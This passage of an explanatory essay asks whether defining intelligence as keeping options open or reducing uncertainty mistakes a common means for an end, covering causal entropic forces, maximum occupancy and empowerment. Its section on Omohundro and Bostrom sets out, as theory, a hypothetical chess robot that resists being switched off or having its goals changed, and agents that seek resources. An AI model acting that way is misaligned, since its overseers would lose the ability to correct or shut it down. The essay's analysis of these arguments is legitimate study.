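# Do Definitions of Intelligence as Option-Keeping or Uncertainty Reduction Mistake a Common Means for a Final Goal?

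## Final goals, instrumental goals and two ways of defining intelligence

Researchers have tried two ways of defining intelligence broadly enough to cover people, animals and machines. One treats intelligence as a system's ability to reach its goals, whatever they are. The other treats it as a drive, usually to keep future options open or to reduce uncertainty about the world. Critics of the drive approach object that open options and good information help with almost any goal, so a theorist who sees intelligent systems pursuing them may have mistaken a very common means for an end. The dispute rests on an old distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve something else.

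Suppose a woman puts a tenth of her salary into a savings account every month without knowing what she will spend it on, which might be a house, a year off or a hospital bill. Her bank statements can't show whether she saves for its own sake or as a means to something else, because a miser who loves money for itself would have the same statements. The two would behave differently only in circumstances that may never arise. If both learned that they could never spend the money, she would stop saving and the miser would continue.

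### Final, instrumental and definitional goals

A final goal (sometimes called a "terminal goal") is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach something else the agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made these terms standard in writing about artificial intelligence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his book, reports finding no definition of "final goal" in the book and defines it as an agent's reason for being, to which the agent tailors everything else it does.

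That description suits an imaginary machine better than it suits people, who have several final goals at once and sometimes acquire new ones on purpose. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of someone who doesn't care much for children but decides to have one, foreseeing that she will come to value the child for its own sake. The same thing can also be both a final and an instrumental goal for one person. Most of us want to stay alive for its own sake, and also because we have to be alive to achieve our other goals. So we can't tell whether a goal is final or instrumental without knowing why the agent wants it.

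An instrumental goal is convergent if it is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Money is an example, at least where it can be spent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares such goals to what the political philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want.

A definitional goal is one that a system must have for a word to apply to it. Wanting money is a definitional goal for misers, because a man who stops wanting it is no longer a miser, however much he has. "Strong" requires no particular goal, since we can call a weightlifter strong without knowing what she wants to lift. If keeping options open is a definitional goal of intelligence, then "intelligent" works like "miser", and a system that didn't aim to keep its options open would not count as intelligent, even if it did everything else well.

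A goal that is part of a definition need not be a final goal. Investors seek a return by definition, but most want it for the sake of something else. So a definition that requires a system to pursue X leaves open whether the system pursues X for its own sake, unless the theory provides no further goal for X to serve.

### What almost any goal recommends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the modern argument for convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal, whatever it may be, by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so by its own values shutdown is a very bad outcome, and it has a reason to prevent it. That reason follows from its goal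 of playing chess, even though no designer gave it a wish to survive.

By the same reasoning, Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and improve themselves, to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), and to behave roughly like the rational agents of economics. They would also protect their utility functions from change, the machinery that measures utility from corruption, and themselves from harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals.

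Bostrom generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that achieving certain instrumental goals makes an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in most situations, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue those instrumental goals. He discusses five and, for each, names conditions under which an agent has less reason, or none, to pursue it.

| Bostrom's category | Why so many goals recommend it | Where the reason gives out |
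|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Exact copies could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity | A later self with the same goals will go on serving them | Others will only trade with an agent whose goals have changed, or storing the old goals costs too much |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | Reliable expert advice is at hand, or thinking costs more than it brings in |
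| Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | The technology costs too much to develop, or the agent has no use for it |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal | The agent has no cheap way to gather resources, or rivals already hold them |

The right-hand column matters for what follows because an instrumental goal lapses when it no longer serves a final goal. Bostrom's best illustration is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain because it has little further use for it.

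Neither author has a separate heading for open options or low uncertainty. Survival and resources both leave an agent with more options later, and Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement, where he gives the usual measure of its value. This is the expected value of the best decision an agent can make with the information, minus the expected value of the best decision it can make without it. In the standard models the difference is never negative, which helps explain why so many agents want to know more. But it is zero for information that will never affect a decision. Bostrom adds that these models assume that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that agents cannot see into one another's minds, and that both assumptions often fail.

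The word "drive" can be misleading here. Omohundro uses it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests an inner tug, like hunger. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for most adults, yet nobody has a drive to do it. Omohundro also starts from an arbitrary goal and derives the drive, whereas the definitions under dispute start from the drive.

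### The orthogonality thesis

Along with convergence, which concerns means, Bostrom defends a claim about ends called the orthogonality thesis. He states it loosely on purpose: in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about calculating the decimals of pi.

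The thesis is worded loosely to allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not imply that giving a highly intelligent system whichever goal one likes would be easy.

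Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, more bluntly calls the thesis false if "taken literally". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what they were. He then defends a claim about which agents can exist: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals." He argues that anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goal *G*, no efficient real-world system that pursues *G* can exist. It would follow that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources could not design such a system, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe, and for most goals he is surely right. He concedes that the argument does not prove the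 thesis for the agents that people could build.

Both authors use "intelligence" in a narrow sense. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and observes only that such a man could plan superbly. The thesis is very plausible when "intelligence" has this meaning, but it does not by itself refute someone who uses the word for a drive instead.

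### Intelligence as ability

The best-known ability-based definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. Robert Sternberg, for example, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, such as good grades for one person and playing basketball well for another. Legg and Hutter reduced the common features to one sentence, which they then wrote as a formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

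$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The terms are as follows.

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and of each next reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that tells the agent how good its situation is.
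- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

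The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is its expected success summed over every computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit at least some regularity in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can run AIXI or compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests for later work.

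Two of their examples show that this measure credits means, including information, only when they lead to reward. In one, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward or climb for none, but sliding down after a climb gives more reward than resting would have. Agents that look only one step ahead stay at the bottom, while a better agent climbs in order to slide, even though climbing has no value in itself. In the other example, the world is enormously complex, but the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. An agent that worked out the whole structure of that world would score no higher there than one that did nothing.

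Legg and Hutter's definition arguably builds in a drive too, a drive for reward. They partly concede this, saying that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed", but they answer that the framework leaves open what produces the reward. Similarly, a dog that works for treats has a fixed goal in the narrow sense, but its trainer can still teach it many different tricks. Their answer seems right up to a point, because the environment determines what earns reward, whereas keeping options open and reducing uncertainty are already specific aims. Yet the measure is not perfectly neutral about goals, since a cunning agent that pursued its own purpose and ignored the reward signal would score badly. Legg and Hutter also require an agent to have some goal, on the ground that its intelligence would otherwise be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

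Armstrong reaches a similar position without a formula. He thinks the word "intelligence" carries too many connotations and prefers to speak of efficiency. By an intelligent agent he means an "efficient agent", one that can achieve its goals in varied and general situations, regardless of how it works inside.

### Intelligence as a drive

Drive-based definitions specify what an intelligent agent pursues. In the theory of causal entropic forces, intelligent behaviour comes from a push towards states that keep the widest variety of future paths open. In empowerment theory, agents have a built-in motive to reach states where their actions can carry the most information to their later observations, which is roughly a motive to have control. In active inference, the branch of free-energy theory that deals with action, an agent chooses actions by minimising a quantity that combines the outcomes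 it prefers with the information it expects to gain.

Each theory fits a good deal of behaviour, but such a fit is easy to find. Armstrong suggests an informal test for whether an agent has a goal: it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. An agent that ended up with plenty of options wherever it started would pass the same test for options, but the chess robot and the woman with the savings account might pass it too. If keeping options open or reducing uncertainty helps with almost every goal, it is unclear what could show that intelligence is the pursuit of either.

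## Intelligence as maximizing the entropy of future paths

The physics paper *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) gives the most literal version of the idea that intelligence keeps options open. It proposes a force that pushes a system towards the states from which the widest variety of futures can follow. When Wissner-Gross and Freer added this force to computer simulations, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, and a disc used a smaller disc to knock a third one out of a tube. They had not programmed either result as a goal.

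### Paths instead of arrangements

In statistical physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements ("microstates") are compatible with what we can observe of a system (its "macrostate"). Differences in entropy can act like a force. A long chain molecule has few arrangements in which it is stretched out and very many in which it is crumpled, so random jostling tends to pull its ends together. The usual formula for such a force is

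$$F(X_0) = T\,\nabla_X S(X)\big|_{X_0}$$

where $S$ is the entropy, $X_0$ is the present macrostate and $T$ is the temperature. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slope, so the force points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this formula and changed what counts as a microstate. Their microstate is a whole path, meaning everything the system does between now and a later time $\tau$, the horizon. All the paths that start from the same present state make up one macrostate. Its entropy is the causal path entropy:

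$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int_{x(t)} \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows the path $x(t)$ if it starts in the state $x(0)$. The integral adds up the contributions of all the paths, and $k_B$ is a constant that converts the result into physical units. The entropy is high if the system could follow many different paths with similar probabilities. The causal entropic force is then

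$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets how strong the force is. It and the horizon $\tau$ are the only two free parameters.

For example, suppose a walker stands on one of five cells in a row and takes two steps. At each step it moves one cell left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it must move inwards. We measure the entropy of its paths in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

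| Starting cell | Possible paths, with their probabilities | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-2-1 (1/2), 1-2-3 (1/2) | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2-1-2 (1/2), 2-3-2 (1/4), 2-3-4 (1/4) | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 3-2-1, 3-2-3, 3-4-3, 3-4-5 (1/4 each) | 2 bits |
| 4 | 4-5-4 (1/2), 4-3-4 (1/4), 4-3-2 (1/4) | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 5-4-5 (1/2), 5-4-3 (1/2) | 1 bit |

From cell 2, the path with probability 1/2 contributes 1/2 × 1 bit and the other two contribute 1/4 × 2 bits each, for a total of 1.5 bits. The entropy rises towards the middle from both ends, so the force pushes the walker to cell 3 and is zero there. The result depends on the horizon. With one step instead of two, the five entropies would be 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 bits, and cell 3 would be no better than cell 2.

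Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes. It vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero, because the paths have no time to differ. It also vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere. For example, if we joined the five cells into a ring, every cell would have 2 bits. The third case is a deterministic system with deterministic surroundings, because only one path then leads from each state.

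This last case shows that an "option" in the theory is a path the system might take as its surroundings push it around at random. Nothing in the formula represents a choice, so "freedom of action" is an interpretation of the formula.

### The four simulations

In the simulations, a heat bath supplies the noise by giving the parts under the force a new random push at regular intervals. The causal entropic force is then an average of the possible first pushes, each weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure this diversity over every part of the system, even if the force acts on only one. This is important in the puzzles described below, where one disc can raise the entropy by freeing another.

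In the simplest simulation, the force pushes a single particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, by contrast, the particle's average position would drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would remain where it started.

In the second simulation, a pole hangs from a cart, and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the cart can move an upright pole to any other angle with little energy. Spinning the pole would also have taken it through many angles, but it would have committed the pole to turning in one direction.

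The third simulation copies experiments on tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal and a small disc for a tool. Another small disc, the object, sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The force acted only on the large disc. The large disc bumped the tool into the tube, the tool knocked the object loose, and the large disc then pushed the object around, which the paper describes as a sort of "play".

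Wissner-Gross and Freer based their cooperation puzzle on tests in which two animals must each pull one end of a rope at the same time. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each under its own causal entropic force. The discs lined up and pushed down together on two handles joined by a string, which brought a third disc within reach of both.

The designers made many choices that helped produce these behaviours, though they gave the discs no instruction to fetch anything. They decided which parts the force acted on and put the object where freeing it would open up many new paths. They made the tube wide enough for the tool but too narrow for the animal. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag that made pulling together work much better than pulling alone, although they also made the task harder by starting the two discs from uneven positions. The behaviours appeared when the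 force was strong enough to overpower the system's own dynamics (for example, to lift the pole) and the horizon was longer than those dynamics take (for example, for the pole to swing through a semicircle). The simulations therefore show that the force can produce tool use and cooperation in worlds set up this way, but not that chimpanzees use tools for the same reason.

### From a model of behaviour to a definition of intelligence

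Wissner-Gross and Freer were cautious in the paper. They offered a "first step" towards a physical link between intelligence and entropy and suggested a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. They didn't mention intelligence in their concluding paragraph.

Wissner-Gross was much bolder with journalists. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), which came out the same day as the paper, he called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He also said that Entropica, the software behind the simulations, chose its own objective.

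In a later TEDx talk, Wissner-Gross compared his equation to E = mc² and said that intelligence is a force that acts to maximize future freedom of action. He showed a video in which Entropica balanced the pole, played Pong against itself and traded a simulated stock, all supposedly without a goal. He added that ordinary goal-seeking follows from the same drive. He repeated the claim in a short 2014 essay for Edge, *Intelligence As a Property*. He urged scientists to stop treating intelligence as a static property, and described upright walking, tool use and cooperation as side effects of a process that tries to maximize future freedom of action.

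This claim goes well beyond the paper. If a force produces tool use, it is one way of getting tool use, and there may be many others. Saying that intelligence *is* the force makes keeping options open the goal of intelligence by definition. It also makes this a final goal, because the equation contains no further goal for the open options to serve. Nobody had asked Entropica to balance a pole, but its designers had still given it a goal, which was to maximize a particular quantity.

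Other researchers have used the same mathematics without drawing this conclusion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the cart-and-pole example but treats open options as a means for an AI system to maximize its utility, which makes them an instrumental goal. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a statement about our own ignorance, which does not require the agent to want anything. If we know nothing about where an agent is heading, we should consider all its available future paths equally likely, and this can make some next moves more likely than others. For example, a walker on cell 2 has three possible two-step paths, two of which begin with a step to the right, so we should give that step a probability of 2/3.

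### Objections to the physics and the mathematics

In *The New Yorker* in May 2013, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the theory's physics make-believe. They argued that gas particles don't gather in the centre of their container and that no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) made the milder criticism that the models describe behaviour without explaining it and give no evidence that such a force exists.

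The science writer Ball (2013) defended the paper in *Stuck in the middle again*. He replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, because the answer helps them see which features of a phenomenon are essential. He found the paper sober but the Entropica video "rather over the top". He also quoted Davis, who attributed the disagreement to their disciplines. Davis said a physicist may be pleased that one simple equation yields something like intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power. Ball's defence seems fair to the paper, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence is this force, because that claim is about actual minds, not an imaginary rule.

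Another difficulty is that the simulated discs respond to paths that lie in their future, which living things generally can't see, as *how life and death spring from disorder* (2017) points out. Wissner-Gross said there that he was looking for a biologically plausible mechanism. The original paper suggests that an agent could learn a model of its world, use it to imagine many possible futures, and estimate the force from these. That would work in principle, but much of what we normally call intelligence would then lie in the learning and the prediction, and entropy would only determine what the agent used them for.

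Marcus and Davis also gave counterexamples to the definition. An ape offered grapes or cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting to keep its options open. People who marry deliberately give up options, and this doesn't make them irrational or unintelligent. A defender could reply that marriage opens up other futures, but Marcus and Davis anticipated this and argued that the theory then needs a new account of what counts as an option in every case, and that the success of each simulation depends on how it is set up.

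Physicists also published criticism. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, complained that he had reported the main relations a decade earlier in a simpler model, where moving particles form an elastic body. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more serious objection. He argued that the force should be zero in the simulations that seem to demonstrate it.

His argument starts with a system that moves in discrete time steps. At each step its state changes by a predictable amount plus some random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Because each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

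$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\,s_t(x_t)\,\big|\,x_0\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $s_t(x_t)$ is the entropy of the next step from state $x_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states the system might have reached by time $t$ after starting in $x_0$. For Gaussian noise, the entropy of a step depends on the size of the noise, not on the predictable part of the movement. If the noise is equally large everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy. All starting states then have the same path entropy, so the slope is zero and therefore the force is too. Kappen observes that all the published examples have noise of this kind.

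We can see the same effect in the row of five cells by changing one rule. Suppose a walker at either end stays put half the time and moves inwards the other half. Every step then has two equally likely outcomes, so every cell has 2 bits and the force disappears, even though the walker still can't leave the row. The push towards the middle in the original example came entirely from the forced moves at the ends.

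Kappen agrees that absorbing walls, which end a path, could make the entropy depend on the starting point, as the theory requires. But the simulated walls are elastic, and he argues that a bounce only mirrors the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so no entropy is lost. This is right as long as the model records enough to distinguish the bounced path from one that never touched the wall. Some variety is lost if two different pushes can end in the same recorded state, as they do at the ends of the original row. Kappen allows one other exception, for systems with hidden parts, where the next step no longer depends only on the observed state. That could explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

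In continuous time, the problem is that the path entropy diverges as the time steps become shorter. One can replace it with a relative entropy, which measures how far the system's paths differ from those of some reference system. Relative entropy does depend on the starting state, and Kappen grants that its slope might yield the reported force. But the result depends on the reference system, which the paper doesn't specify, so he calls the continuous description incomplete.

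His result for discrete time follows from standard properties of entropy and looks sound on its assumptions. It shows that the formula, read in this way, can't explain the simulations, though they may still have happened as described. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. The missing reference system also makes the complaint about grapes and marriage precise, because someone has to decide which differences between futures count before anyone can measure how varied a system's futures are.

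### The maximum occupancy principle

In a related theory, the agent's own choices supply much of the variety. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states, rather than to maximize reward. Roughly, this means doing many different things and ending up in many different situations. In this theory, food matters only because it provides the energy to keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* says this inverts the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward.

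The agent maximizes the following value:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.
- $\mathcal{H}(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time $t$. It is high if the agent spreads its choices evenly over many actions.
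- $\mathcal{H}(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the entropy of the next state once the agent has acted. It is high if the result of the action is hard to predict.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights for the two kinds of entropy. The first must be positive, and the second can be zero.
- $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that path entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Their agent also tries to survive, even though it isn't rewarded for survival. A dead agent can only "stay" where it is forever, so its future entropy is zero, and an agent that maximizes future entropy will avoid death if it can. Survival is therefore an instrumental goal that serves variety,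 just as avoiding shutdown served chess for Omohundro's chess robot.

On the row of five cells, with two steps, no discounting and only the entropy of actions counted, the best policy on cell 2 is to step right with a probability of 2/3, because that step leads to a cell with more choices. This resembles the causal entropic force, but over longer periods the two produce different behaviour. The causal entropic force pulls the walker to the middle and holds it there. A maximum occupancy agent gains value only by continuing to vary what it does, so it keeps walking up and down the row. In the preprint of their paper, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues criticize the causal entropy approach because its agents tend to stay near a few favoured states.

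They tested their own principle, maximum occupancy, on the cart and pole. In their version, the agent dies if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of its track. The maximum occupancy agent moved all over the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side. Another agent, which received a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed alive, kept the pole close to upright. This second agent behaved much like the causal entropic cart despite having a different objective, so a balanced pole is weak evidence that an agent has either objective.

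In another simulation, agents lived in a grid of four rooms with a food source in each. They lost one unit of energy per step and died when they had none left. The maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms, but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent that maximized food stayed near one source, even though the researchers added enough random actions that its survival matched that of the maximum occupancy agent. A third agent moved purely at random and died before it had seen much of the grid.

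A simulated mouse that maximized the variety of its own actions learned to lure a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a four-legged simulated body with no reward at all, and it learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump or spin. A later paper, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, reports agents that play with objects or use them as tools to reach more of their surroundings. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas (2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the hidden parts of the world.

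The behaviour still depends on the set-up. In open space with no walls, hunger or death, the best policy under the principle is a plain random walk, much as Kappen found no force where the noise is the same everywhere. In their preprint, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that energy levels and deadly states are critical for interesting behaviour. They also claim less about intelligence than Wissner-Gross did in his talk, calling the occupation of path space "a major goal of intelligence", which allows for other goals.

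The choice of $\beta$ also makes a large difference. In one simulation, the agent had a pet that wandered at random behind a fence, which the agent could open or close with a lever. With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time. With $\beta = \alpha$, the agent left it open almost always, which the researchers describe as a basic form of altruism. That description seems generous, because the pet's position is part of the agent's own state and its wandering therefore adds to the agent's score.

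A positive $\beta$ can also attract an agent to noise, which gives it many possible futures but no control over which one happens. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it tried to do. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there, unless they looked far enough ahead to notice that they couldn't reliably reach food.

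## Empowerment: control over future states as a motive

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. Like causal path entropy, it is higher in states that lead to more possible futures, but it counts only futures that the agent can bring about through its own actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* presented it as a general guide for agents with no particular task. A companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), used it to evolve sensors and ways of moving for simulated agents. Both papers sum up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

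### Channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication. A sender transmits a signal $X$ and a receiver gets a signal $Y$, which may differ from $X$ because of noise. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is our uncertainty about what will arrive and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the sender transmitted. The difference is the number of bits that the received signal carries about the transmitted one. It depends partly on how the sender uses the channel, since someone who always sends the same signal conveys nothing. Channel capacity is the mutual information when the sender chooses signals in the best possible way.

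Suppose a panel has four buttons and each lights a different lamp. Its capacity is 2 bits, enough to pick out one of four messages. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, the panel can send only three messages and its capacity falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If every button lights one of the four lamps at random, the capacity is zero. The random panel's lamps vary as much as the working panel's, but nobody could use them to send a message. Noise usually reduces capacity without eliminating it. For example, if a panel has two buttons, and each lights its own lamp nine times out of ten and the other button's lamp the rest of the time, the capacity is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons never failed.

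Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its later observation as the received one. The empowerment of a state $s$ is then

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I\big(A^n;\, S_{t+n}\,\big|\,s\big)$$

- $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, which the agent picks in advance and carries out without looking.
- $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent observes after the last of these actions.
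- $p(a^n)$ is a way of choosing among the possible sequences, and "max" means that we use the way that gives the most information.

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce either of two distinguishable observations has 1 bit of empowerment.

The formula describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Empowerment becomes a motive only when an agent uses it to choose actions, preferring those that lead to states with more empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) points out that the agent then needs a separate value for each situation, because a single average for the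 whole world would not help it choose between them.

### Counting cells on a grid

The original example is an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it can observe its position. Nothing is random, so $H(S\mid A)$ is zero and the empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in $n$ steps, which is $2n^2+2n+1$ in open space. Counting reachable cells also gives the empowerment beside a wall and in a corner.

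| Position | Cells in reach, one step | Empowerment | Cells in reach, two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In open space the agent has 25 two-step sequences, but they lead to only 13 cells because different sequences can end in the same place. Going left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. If the agent picked each action at random, it would end up where it started a fifth of the time, and its final position would carry 3.54 bits of information about its actions. Reaching the capacity of 3.70 bits requires choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

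An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore leave the corner. How far it would go depends on how many steps ahead it looks. An agent that looks one step ahead has no preference among cells that don't touch a wall. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead could reach every cell from any starting point, so all cells would have the same empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, so empowerment can guide only agents whose powers are limited.

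The result also depends on what the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and looked five steps ahead, which gives 61 reachable cells and 5.93 bits in open space. A box that the agent couldn't move got in its way and lowered its empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it could both see and push raised its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

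Someone therefore has to decide which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into the definition by having the designer specify a sensor that selects which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the designer must also choose how much noise the sensor has. Without any noise, an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimals of a single number, and its empowerment would be infinite. Marcus and Davis's complaint about having to settle what counts as an option therefore applies to empowerment too, though here the choice is explicit.

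### Control and randomness

The randomly moving walker on the row of five cells has up to 2 bits of path entropy, but its empowerment is zero in every cell because it has no actions. Conversely, the causal entropic force vanishes in a fully deterministic world, but an agent there can still have plenty of empowerment, as on the grid.

The difference comes from the second term of the mutual information. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' noisy room, for example, the next position of an agent with four neighbouring cells has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing which action the agent chose doesn't reduce that entropy, so the one-step empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0. An empowerment agent therefore gains nothing from the random jumps that can attract a maximum occupancy agent. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes the two parts of the formula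 as the diversity of the states an agent can reach and its certainty about where it is going.

This makes empowerment a better measure of what we ordinarily mean by keeping options open. A gambler who has put all her savings on one spin of a roulette wheel faces many different futures, but she has fewer options than she had before the bet.

But control over one's observations is not always useful. The companion paper describes an animal that lives in total darkness. If the animal can't produce light, its eyes add nothing to its empowerment, and evolution guided by empowerment would remove them. If it can produce a flash and see it, this process would keep both its eyes and its ability to flash, even if the flash were useless to it.

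### Behaviour without a task

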